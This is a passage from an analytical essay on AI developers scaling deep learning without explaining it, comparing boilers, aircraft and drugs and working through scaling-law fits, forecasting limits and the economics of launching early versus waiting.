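Research helped, but slowly. After an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed some 60 people in 1830, the federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Between 1831 and 1836 its team ran experiments, which included blowing up boilers in a quarry. They disproved the popular theory that water inside a boiler splits into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen explodes. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few people on the rivers knew of it. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long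 extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000.

An 1838 law required inspections but gave inspectors no criteria, and Langlois and colleagues find that it had no effect. An 1852 law required inspectors to test every boiler once a year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. In their main regression, explosions per mile were about 65 per cent lower after this law than the earlier trend and the other variables would imply, though other changes at the time may account for part of the drop. The test did not depend on a theory of steam, because a boiler that holds at one and a half times its working pressure will probably hold at its working pressure.

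In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson takes a harsher view of this history. She writes that whenever technology got ahead of its science, accidents increased until science and engineering caught up, and that safety fixes for boilers failed because engineers did not fully understand what went on inside them. The river figures don't fit this account well, since the explosion rate fell well before engineers had a good understanding of boilers.

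Later figures suggest that scientific knowledge was not enough to prevent boiler explosions either, and that someone had to turn it into rules and get people to follow them. Thermodynamics was about thirty years old in 1880, when 170 boilers exploded in the United States and killed 259 people, according to an insurer's records in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) counts more than 2,000 explosions in the decade from 1880. Boilers became larger in that period, and many users raised the pressure to get more work out of them, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. In 1905 a boiler explosion in a Massachusetts shoe factory killed 58 people. ASME produced its first full boiler code in 1914.

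### Aircraft

The aeroplane supports LeCun less than it seems to, because although practice ran ahead of theory, the Wright brothers succeeded through the kind of simple experiment that Rahimi and Recht wanted. Otto Lilienthal had measured the lift of curved wings before his death in 1896. When the Wrights' own gliders produced less lift than they had calculated from published tables, they built a wind tunnel in 1901 and tested as many as 200 small model wings. They flew in December 1903 without a mathematical theory of why a wing lifts. Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski worked one out between 1902 and 1906, and Ludwig Prandtl made it usable for designing real wings at about the end of the First World War, some fifteen years after the Wrights' flight.

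Most of the people killed by early aeroplanes had chosen to fly them. By the time airlines carried large numbers of passengers, aerodynamics was a mature science, but designers still didn't fully understand how repeated pressurisation could fatigue a cabin's metal. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952 with a cabin pressurised for high altitudes. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air and 56 people died. Investigators put the fuselage of another Comet in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure to simulate repeated flights, until the metal split from fatigue. They could find the cause because they could isolate the part that had failed and test it.

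### Drugs

Medicine has gone furthest in relying on treatments without being able to explain them. In 1948 Britain's Medical Research Council published a trial of streptomycin, a new antibiotic, in patients with tuberculosis. The researchers randomly assigned 107 patients to bed rest with the drug or bed rest alone. After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died, compared with 14 of the other 52. Biologists worked out how the drug kills bacteria only later. The researchers could test it without knowing this, because random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in every respect except the drug, including ones nobody has thought of.

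An explanation can take decades to arrive. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and John Vane explained its main mechanism in 1971. Aspirin relieved many people's pain in those 72 years, so withholding it until it was understood would also have done harm.

Selling a drug that was neither understood nor properly tested could be disastrous. A German company sold thalidomide as a sedative from 1957 to 1961, and about 10,000 children worldwide were born with malformations because their mothers had taken it during pregnancy. In 1962 the United States began to require manufacturers to show in controlled studies that a new drug works, but not to explain how.

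Drug trials are weak at finding rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 50,000, there is a 94 per cent chance that it will injure none of the 3,000 people who take it in a trial. In general, if none of n patients suffers a harm, the researchers can be 95 per cent confident only that its rate is below about 3/n. Doctors had given aspirin to feverish children for some eighty years before studies around 1980 linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness. American doctors reported 555 cases in 1980, and the number fell sharply after public warnings.

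In 2019 Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, described "intellectual debt", which people take on when they use an answer now and put off finding out why it is right. He based the phrase on technical debt, the programmers' name for a shortcut that someone will have to fix later. Intellectual debt may be worth taking on, as it was with aspirin, an example Zittrain used.

Zittrain worried particularly about intellectual debts combining. Researchers usually test a drug on its own, but patients take several at once. Ten drugs form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. A doctor who knows how the drugs work can judge which pairs to worry about. The same problem arises when one unexplained model uses another's output and their developers have tested them only separately.

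### What carries over to deep learning

Taken literally, Amodei's claim is too strong. Steamboat engineers ran boilers for decades with wrong ideas about why they burst, and doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it worked. Even growing things without understanding them has precedents, since farmers bred wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. In a footnote, Amodei himself lists economies and brain development among the systems that people understand in principle but not in detail.

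A narrower version of the claim is more convincing. A large language model is a manufactured product whose internal working parts nobody designed, and people use it for an enormous range of tasks. It is hard to find an earlier product that combined these features. A boilermaker who didn't know why boilers burst still knew what each part was for, because someone had put it there for a purpose. With a drug, the unexplained part is the human body, which no company designed.

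The comparison also depends on how failures spread. A second history by ASME describes the effects of boiler failures as local. Many failures of deep learning are local too, since a chatbot's wrong answer mainly harms whoever relies on it. But a developer serves the same weights to all its customers, so every copy has the same faults. Thalidomide is a closer parallel than the boiler here, because every tablet contained the same molecule.

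Boilermakers benefited from a stable design, so an engineer who improved a steamboat's water pump did not have to relearn each season what the pump did. Language models have also mostly kept the same architecture, the transformer, since soon after Google researchers introduced it in 2017, but their weights are much less stable. Developers release new models every few months, and a fault that engineers have traced in one set of weights may be absent from the next or take a different form there.

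Nguyen asks why nobody calls medicine alchemy, given how much doctors don't know. He gives two reasons. First, researchers in mature sciences can place a question at a level, such as the cell or the molecule, but when a network behaves oddly, it is often unclear whether the cause lies in single neurons, the interaction of layers, the training procedure or the data. Second, chemists can write down a molecule's formula, while the features inside a network seldom have an obvious meaning. These are differences of degree, and researchers may reduce them, but for now they make it hard to test a failed part on its own, as the Comet investigators did.

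Developers can use controlled trials more easily than inspections like those for boilers. A company can show two versions of a model to randomly chosen users and compare the results. But researchers in a drug trial state in advance which outcome they will measure, and a general-purpose model has no single outcome to measure. Tests can also miss rare harms, as drug trials can. If 10,000 test conversations contain no serious failure, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, provided that real conversations resemble the tests. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would allow up to about 30,000 failures daily. Some developers hope to find the failures that testing misses by learning from public use.

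AI researchers can study their subject much more easily than the team in the quarry could. They can copy a network exactly, run it thousands of times, disable one part and see what changes, usually without hurting anyone. Nguyen points out that code and mathematics specify the whole network, so theorists don't have to wonder whether their model matches the real object. Explanations could therefore come faster than they did for boilers, if enough people work on them.

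### What researchers get credit for

Rahimi thought that the field gave researchers too little reason to do this work. The news report *Google AI Expert* describes some remedies that he and several colleagues proposed in 2018. They wanted researchers to remove the parts of a new method one at a time, check whether it still works, and run basic sanity tests on the results. Suppose a new network with an unusual kind of layer, a longer training run and a better learning rate scores three points more than its predecessor. If removing the unusual layer lowers the score by only 0.2 points, the layer is not the main reason for the improvement.

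In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained that papers often failed to identify the source of their gains and presented speculation as explanation. They gave examples but did not count how common the fault was. The same year, Mario Lucic and colleagues at Google published a more systematic test of one small area. They compared several versions of a type of image-generating network, each presented as an improvement, and found that most reached similar scores with enough tuning.

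Abeba Birhane and colleagues (2022) read 100 highly cited papers from the conferences NeurIPS and ICML, published in 2008–09 and 2018–19, and recorded what researchers presented as good about their work. According to Jeffares and van der Schaar, who cite the study, 96 per cent of the papers appealed to performance, 89 per cent appealed to generalisation, and over half included claims that the work applied to the real world. This is good evidence of what successful researchers think they need to mention, but weaker evidence that they neglect explanation, because a paper can report a high score and also explain it.

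Much of this emphasis comes from benchmarks, standard tests that score every model. Nguyen describes researchers using the same score to judge a model and to decide how to change it next. A team can try a hundred variants and keep the one with the best score without forming a hypothesis about any of them. Medical researchers can't work like this, because failed treatments would hurt patients.

The loop also produces gains that aren't real. Suppose a team tests 100 variants on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, and each variant has a true accuracy of 80 per cent. Chance typically moves each score by about 1.3 points. If the errors are independent, the best variant will score about 83 per cent, leaving the team to explain a three-point improvement that is due only to chance. A real gain may also come from something other than the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Nguyen cites image classifiers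 that recognised cows much more readily on grass than on a beach, which suggests that they had partly learned to recognise pasture.

In defence of benchmarks, AlexNet's victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest persuaded many researchers to take deep networks seriously when theory gave them little reason to. If LeCun is right that a preference for proofs had held neural networks back for a decade, a contest that didn't require proofs was a good way to correct this.

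The size of the conferences probably adds to the pressure. NeurIPS, then called NIPS, received about 3,200 submissions in 2017; it received more than 21,000 in 2025. Reviewers have a few weeks to judge several papers each, and they can compare two scores faster than they can check an explanation. This may lead them to favour results, though the growth in submissions does not show that they do.

Explanatory work is not scarce in absolute terms. Jeffares and van der Schaar searched the papers accepted at leading conferences in 2024 for mentions of three popular puzzles: double descent, grokking (the delayed learning that the OpenAI researchers saw in their addition models) and lottery tickets. They found at least one of these terms in 149 papers at NeurIPS, 132 at ICML and 108 at ICLR. A paper that mentions a puzzle doesn't necessarily study it, but the original papers on the three puzzles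 had been cited 7,272 times in total by June 2025.

Jeffares and van der Schaar complain that researchers often explain the wrong things. The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that would perform as well if trained alone. Training only the small network would save a lot of computation, but the usual way to find it is to train the large one first. Jonathan Frankle, who proposed the hypothesis, has said that he no longer thinks people should work on it as a research area. Attempts to produce standard grokking in realistic settings had also failed when Jeffares and van der Schaar wrote. They would use such puzzles to test broad theories, and they see little value in solving each one for its own sake. This is compatible with Rahimi's request for experiments whose lessons other people could use.

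### Industry's share of the research

While researchers argued about these habits, much of the work moved into companies. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, 2023) found that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2020, up from about 21 per cent in 2004. Industry built 96 per cent of the largest models in 2021, up from 11 per cent in 2010, and its 2021 models had on average 29 times as many parameters as academic ones. Companies, alone or with universities, had the leading result on the benchmarks studied 91 per cent of the time in 2020, up from 62 per cent before 2017. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable models in 2024, using a broader list of models.

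The shift makes some explanatory work harder. A university group can repeat the random-label experiment, but it can't train a frontier model twice to find out which change in the data caused a new behaviour. Company researchers could, but their employers would need a reason to pay for it, and may prefer to spend the money elsewhere if they accept Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods with more computation tend to beat human insight.

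Yet companies have also produced some of the best explanatory work. Several of the researchers who ran the random-label experiment worked at Google, and Microsoft researchers were central to the work on learning rates and network width. The figures therefore show that a small number of firms increasingly decide which questions researchers can study at full scale, not that industry opposes understanding. Amodei, who runs one of those firms, wrote in 2025 that interpretability got less attention than the constant release of new models, although he considered it arguably more important. He urged academics to work on it, partly because much of it does not need huge amounts of computation.

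Critics were still making Rahimi's complaint in 2026. *Position* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026), an ICML paper, argues that machine learning has split into engineers who pursue benchmark scores and theorists who prove results about idealised networks. On this account, reviewers reward size and intricacy as signs of depth, a bias the paper calls a "complexity premium". Large laboratories have the resources for both, while a small group with a clear idea and a cheap experiment struggles to publish.

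Diaz-Rodriguez wants researchers to state an idea, derive an observable effect it predicts in real networks, and design an experiment to look for that effect. For example, if the theory of infinitely wide networks describes real networks at all, a wide network should follow the straight-line approximation early in training, and the match should improve with width and weaken as the network learns features. Lee and colleagues compared real networks with the approximation in 2019. Such an experiment can provide evidence against a theory even if it doesn't set a benchmark record.

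The weak point in the argument is the complexity premium. Diaz-Rodriguez makes a reasonable case that it exists but doesn't measure it, and the same is true of much of the criticism since 2017. Conference organisers could measure it by sending some reviewers a paper with a simple explanatory experiment, sending others the same paper with a record benchmark score added, and comparing the marks.

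## How scaling laws made an unexplained method fit to invest in

A company deciding whether to pay for a large training run needs to know roughly what the money will buy. From 2020 on, developers could use scaling laws to forecast the loss a training run would reach. These forecasts are accurate enough over a wide range of budgets that companies could reasonably commit large sums to a method nobody could explain. However, scaling laws don't determine whether a lower loss is worth its price.

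### The bitter lesson

The belief that more computation leads to better AI is older than the scaling laws. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the problem. In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

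Sutton argues that researchers plan as if their computation were fixed, so adding their own knowledge looks like the best way to improve a program. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and the methods that can use more of it overtake the others in slightly more time than a typical project takes. He also concluded that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, and that researchers should build only the methods that can discover them. If he is right, nobody should expect to be able to say what a trained network contains.

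Sutton chose his own examples, and in most of them success was easy to score. For an investor, though, the lesson's main weakness is that it contains no numbers. A company can't use it to predict whether ten times the computation will make a model slightly better or far better, or to decide whether to spend the money on a larger model or on more text. And if computation keeps getting cheaper, a company has as much reason to wait as to spend.

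### A formula for the loss

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a language model's loss falls predictably as the model grows. They recommended that a developer with ten times the computation make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as many tokens, the words and word fragments into which developers split text. Developers likewise put most of their extra computation into model size. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on 300 billion tokens.

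At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues checked this advice by training over 400 models. Their paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. The earlier team had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run. Engineers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so a model measured partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point. Using one schedule therefore made short runs look worse than they were and distorted the comparison between using larger models and using more text.

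Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to their results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The loss L is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, since text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

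For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, here about 6 × 10²³. With ten times the computation, split evenly, N and D each grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.16. The model then has about 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens, and the formula gives

1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86

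The typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to the right token rises from about 14.4 to 15.5 per cent, a small gain for ten times the computation. Further gains take steadily more computation. Halving the second term takes about 7.7 times as many parameters, halving the third takes about 12 times as much text, and doing both takes about 90 times the computation.

The formula was immediately useful for dividing a computing budget between model size and training text. It predicts a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher's size and amount of text, higher than for the 70-billion-parameter model, although Gopher used nearly as much computation. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained that smaller model, called Chinchilla, and it clearly beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it scored more than 7 percentage points higher. It was also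 cheaper to run because it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

The general shape of the formula came from theory, but its constants had to be fitted to data. Theoretical results for simpler cases suggested exponents of about one half, which would mean that ten times the computation removes 44 per cent of the avoidable loss. With the fitted exponents, it removes 29 per cent. Simon and colleagues count such laws among the ways theory has begun to help engineers allocate computation, but nobody can yet derive the exponents for a realistic model.

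### An error in the fit

The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97, and ten times the computation lowers it to 1.92.

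The original team had averaged the fitting errors over the runs instead of adding them up, and the resulting small numbers caused the fitting program to stop too early. Rounding the exponents for publication made the fit worse. The reported margins of error were also so narrow that achieving them would have required about 600,000 training runs. The team confirmed the fitting mistake.

The correction mattered less for budgets than it might have. The faulty fit implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues had also used two other methods, and they trained Chinchilla with 20, which is about what the corrected fit gives. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) repeated the derivation with deliberate perturbations and found that the guidance still held. However, the correction reduces the forecast gain from a tenfold increase in computation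 by about a quarter.

In both cases, researchers found the mistake by taking more measurements or re-analysing old ones, without a theory of deep learning. This supports the view that forecasts can improve without explanations. But developers had already followed the 2020 advice in building several very large models, and with a good theory, they might have known beforehand that it was wrong.

### The GPT-4 forecast

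Chinchilla used much more computation than its trial runs, but OpenAI extrapolated considerably further for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted the model's final loss by fitting the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is computation, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It measured the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of training. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and the forecast was highly accurate.

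OpenAI wanted predictable scaling because tuning a model of GPT-4's size by trial and error would have cost too much. Engineers could experiment with small runs instead. If the large run costs 100 million dollars, a trial run with one ten-thousandth of the computation costs about 10,000 dollars, and fifty of them cost half a per cent as much as the large run. Engineers could also compare the large run with the forecast to see whether something had gone wrong.

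OpenAI's successful forecast is strong evidence that developers can predict loss, but the evidence comes from OpenAI itself. The company withheld the model's size and how much computation was used to train it, citing competition and safety, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation. Companies also have less reason to publish forecasts that fail.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) had already claimed that scaling laws "de-risk investments" in larger models. They do reduce the risk that a company spends a fortune on training and the model's loss barely falls, but the company still bears the risk that customers won't pay for the improvement. The paper also acknowledges that performance on a particular task can change abruptly and unpredictably with scale.

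### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) gives the example of adding large numbers, which models above a certain size could do accurately when told to work step by step. On BIG-Bench, a collection of 202 tasks, performance tends to rise with scale overall, but *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) notes that on a single task it may rise slowly, jump, remain flat, drop or fluctuate.

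In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. If the answer to a sum has ten digits and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 to 0.98, the share of correct answers rises from 0.1 to 3 to 35 to 82 per cent. The ability therefore seems to appear suddenly when researchers count only whole answers, even though the model's accuracy on each digit improved gradually.

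The argument probably explains many apparent jumps. It is less reassuring to someone buying a model, because the buyer needs whole answers to be right, and a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. A developer can use accuracy on digits to forecast accuracy on whole answers only if they know in advance that digits are the right thing to count.

OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of programming problems that a model passes by writing code that works. It predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which changes smoothly as computation increases, from models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, divided the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended. The predictions were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest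 one.

The method worked only for problems that even the small models could solve occasionally, because a limited number of attempts isn't enough to tell a very low success rate from zero. OpenAI therefore had to leave out the problems where a new ability would be most surprising.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) describes a different difficulty with multiple-choice tests. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 0.2 to 0.3, but also raises the probability of one wrong option from 0.1 to 0.35. It now picks the wrong option, even though it has become better at predicting the right one. To forecast the score, a developer would also have to forecast the probabilities of particular wrong answers.

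Some trends reverse as models get larger. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was worth taking given its odds, larger models had done worse than smaller ones. Anyone who extrapolated from that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but it did well.

The loss is an even weaker guide to how a model will behave. A model can lower its loss by getting better at predicting abusive text as well as useful text, and *Predictability and Surprise* warns that harmful properties may grow along with helpful ones. The loss is also an average, so if one token in a million comes from a dangerous kind of request, a change of 5 in the loss on those tokens changes the overall loss by only 0.000005, compared with about 0.05 to 0.07 for a tenfold increase in computation.

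### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which recorded how its models' loss had fallen and their abilities had changed. OpenAI tested the models on predicting a fixed snapshot of company code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity equals the loss. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, used the figures to argue for common limits on development, a proposal that Reuters reported Sam Altman had backed.

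The table adds the typical probability of the right token, calculated on the assumption that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | about 45% or more | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
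| Model that OpenAI tested on open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on those problems |

(These figures can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.94, which comes from different text.)

Pachocki describes mathematicians at OpenAI watching the model resolve one question after another that they had long thought about, though the figure had only fallen from 0.8 to 0.76. He writes that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which figure. He expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. A company could justify buying more chips with a prediction this vague, but could hardly use it to plan a product or a safety test.

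The figures also don't prove that the lower loss caused the new abilities. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that these models were improving in many ways at once. The model that did the mathematics may also have had better later training.

The loss figures may also be hard to compare, because loss per token depends on how the text is split into tokens. If a model's total loss on a file is 1,000, its loss per token is 1.0 when the file is split into 1,000 tokens and 1.11 when it is split into 900, though the predictions are equally good overall. OpenAI changed how it splits text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. Microsoft's figure of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model is easier to compare with OpenAI's recent figures, because Microsoft used the same test data and the same tokens.

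### Progress without a lower loss

According to thezvi, OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. OpenAI's models became much more capable in that time. If the chart is right, most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason at length before answering. One limitation of the metric, according to Pachocki, is that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.

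In the same period OpenAI invested heavily in pretraining, apparently with poor returns. Many people found GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, disappointing. Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. OpenAI then used less computation to pretrain GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.5.

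The scaling laws had not necessarily failed, since they did not predict that a larger model would write better code than a rival's smaller one. Transformer also gives practical reasons for the pause. Continuing the trend would have taken about 10²⁷ operations and at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had around 500,000 for all purposes, and researchers had found cheaper ways to improve performance.

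Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected an age of research to follow (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). He thought that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do. He had a financial interest in this view, because his new company had raised 3 billion dollars and was betting on research.

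The evidence since then is mixed. OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling steeply again in 2026, which counts against the idea that pretraining had reached its limit. The company attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, but doesn't separate the two, so Sutskever could reasonably credit research with part of it.

### Scaling reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is harder to forecast than pretraining. In pretraining the text stays the same whatever the model does, but in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts, which change as it improves. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve, which climbs slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes this curve as

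R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid/C)^B]

R₀ is the starting score, A the ceiling, C_mid the amount of computation at which the score is halfway between R₀ and A, and B the steepness of the curve. The same paper tests a simpler formula, in which each doubling of computation adds the same number of points. Both formulas fitted the existing results almost perfectly.

The two formulas can still lead to very different budgets. Suppose a model starts at 20 per cent, has reached 40 per cent and has a ceiling of 60 per cent, with B = 1. The simpler formula is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, drawn here tangent to the curve at 40 per cent.

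| Further computation | S-shaped curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| 10 times | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| 100 times | 59.6% | 86.1% |

Doubling the computation tells a developer almost nothing about which formula is right, but at a hundred times the computation, the formulas' predictions could differ enough to affect whether the developer builds a data centre. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, forecasts for mathematics were highly reliable up to twice the computation, but those for coding and planning varied more. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss had covered a ten-thousandfold increase in computation. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because few researchers outside the large companies can afford long training runs, and the companies may have better formulas that they don't publish.

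The S-shaped curve also has a narrow scope. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* fitted it to results on new problems of the same kind as those in training, and generally left out the first 1,500 or so hours of chip time, when the results were less regular. A company therefore can't use a good forecast for one set of mathematics problems to predict how the model will do at legal work. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) also fits scaling laws to reinforcement learning, but argues that no such laws exist for arbitrary tasks. If so, developers will have to find out separately for each kind of task whether they can forecast progress.

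OpenAI became confident in this kind of training well before any of these papers appeared. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that results from an internal project in mid-2023 first persuaded the company that it could scale the training of reasoning models. Outside investors then had no published curve to check this against and had to rely largely on the company's judgement.

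## What investors and companies gain by moving early

A company can use a scaling law to predict roughly what loss a training run will reach, but not to decide whether to pay for the run now or wait until researchers understand the technology better. Waiting also costs the company money, because its rivals keep selling while it waits. A calculation with invented numbers shows when a company that cares only about profit should go ahead, and when that decision is bad for everybody else.

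### Paying now or waiting

A company can build and launch a system now at a cost I. With probability p, the system works well enough for customers to pay for it, and it earns V. The expected profit is

pV − I

If the company waits for a better understanding of the technology, the chance of success rises to q. But rivals win customers during the delay, so success earns only a share s of V:

qsV − I

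The cost is the same in both formulas, so launching now is more profitable whenever p is greater than qs.

Suppose I is 10 billion dollars, V is 50 billion and p is 40 per cent. Launching now has an expected profit of 0.4 × 50 − 10 = 10 billion. If waiting raises p to 60 per cent but loses the company half the market, V falls to 25 billion and the expected profit is 0.6 × 25 − 10 = 5 billion. The company can therefore expect to earn more by launching now. Waiting would be more profitable only if the company kept more than two-thirds of the market.

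Research could also show which projects will fail and save the company the cost of building them. If it could do this with certainty, the company would invest only in the 40 per cent of cases that work, and waiting would be worth 0.4 × (25 − 10) = 6 billion, which is still less than 10 billion.

The decision depends heavily on s, which nobody knows. One reason to commit early is that computing capacity is scarce. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, demand exceeded what it had booked, so it bought $5 billion of extra capacity at short notice, at a significantly higher price. But an early lead may not last. thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth that quarter partly to models that compared poorly with its rivals', and expects growth to recover with a better model.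 If so, a company that delays a release loses customers quickly but can win many of them back, and s may be well above one half.

### Harm that falls on others

Suppose the system might also cause an accident that costs other people 200 billion dollars. The chance of this is 10 per cent if the company launches now and 2 per cent if it waits, because waiting gives engineers time to learn more about what to guard against.

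| Billions of dollars | Launch now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Company's expected profit | 10 | 5 |
| Expected harm to others | 20 | 4 |
| Profit minus harm | −10 | 1 |

The company still prefers to launch, but people as a whole are better off if it waits, because launching harms people who had no part in the decision. Economists call such a harm an externality.

The table leaves out benefits to other people, which can also be very large. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2 per cent of the value their innovations created, with most of the rest going to consumers. In the table's example, launching early would be better for society if its expected benefits to outsiders exceeded those of waiting by more than 11 billion dollars. The table also counts customers lost to rivals as a loss, though society loses little when another company serves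 them. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when the possible harm is enormous or irreversible, and weak for a chatbot's ordinary mistakes.

### Liability and insurance

If courts made the company pay for all the harm it caused, its own expected profit would match the bottom row of the table, and it would wait. Limited liability prevents this because creditors and victims can take the company's assets but normally can't take its shareholders' other property.

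Suppose the company has 30 billion dollars in assets. An accident then costs it 30 billion instead of 200 billion. Its expected payment is 3 billion if it launches now and 0.6 billion if it waits. Launching now therefore brings an expected profit of 7 billion, compared with 4.4 billion for waiting, so it launches. It would wait only if it had more than 62.5 billion dollars to lose. The legal scholar Steven Shavell called this effect of limited assets the judgement-proof problem in 1986.

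A large company has more reason to be careful than a start-up because it has more to lose. A developer with a market value above a trillion dollars would lose a great deal from an accident that cost $200 billion. But it can't lose more than it is worth, so liability gives it no more reason to prevent a $10 trillion accident than a $2 trillion one. Victims may also find it hard to win in court, because they usually have to show what caused the harm, and even the developer may be unable to trace a model's output to a cause.

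Insurance could solve part of the problem. An insurer that understood the risk would charge about 20 billion dollars for an early launch and 4 billion for a later one, so the company would pay for the danger in advance, whatever its assets. But Anthropic told prospective shareholders that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity and expertise of any single insurer, and potentially of the whole industry, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company also said it might be unable to get cover for some liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. A company has legal reasons to include such warnings, so the warnings are weaker evidence than refusals from insurers would be.

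The warnings are still plausible, because AI failures may not be independent. If 1,000 houses each have a 1 per cent chance of burning down, and the fires are unrelated, an insurer can expect about ten claims and will rarely face more than twenty. If 1,000 businesses use the same model and a hidden fault has a 1 per cent chance of affecting them all, the insurer faces either no claims or 1,000. The average number of claims is the same, but the insurer needs far larger reserves. It also has no long record of claims from which to estimate the 1 per cent. Unless the law requires cover, a developer that can't buy insurance can keep selling without it.

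### Why understanding attracts less money

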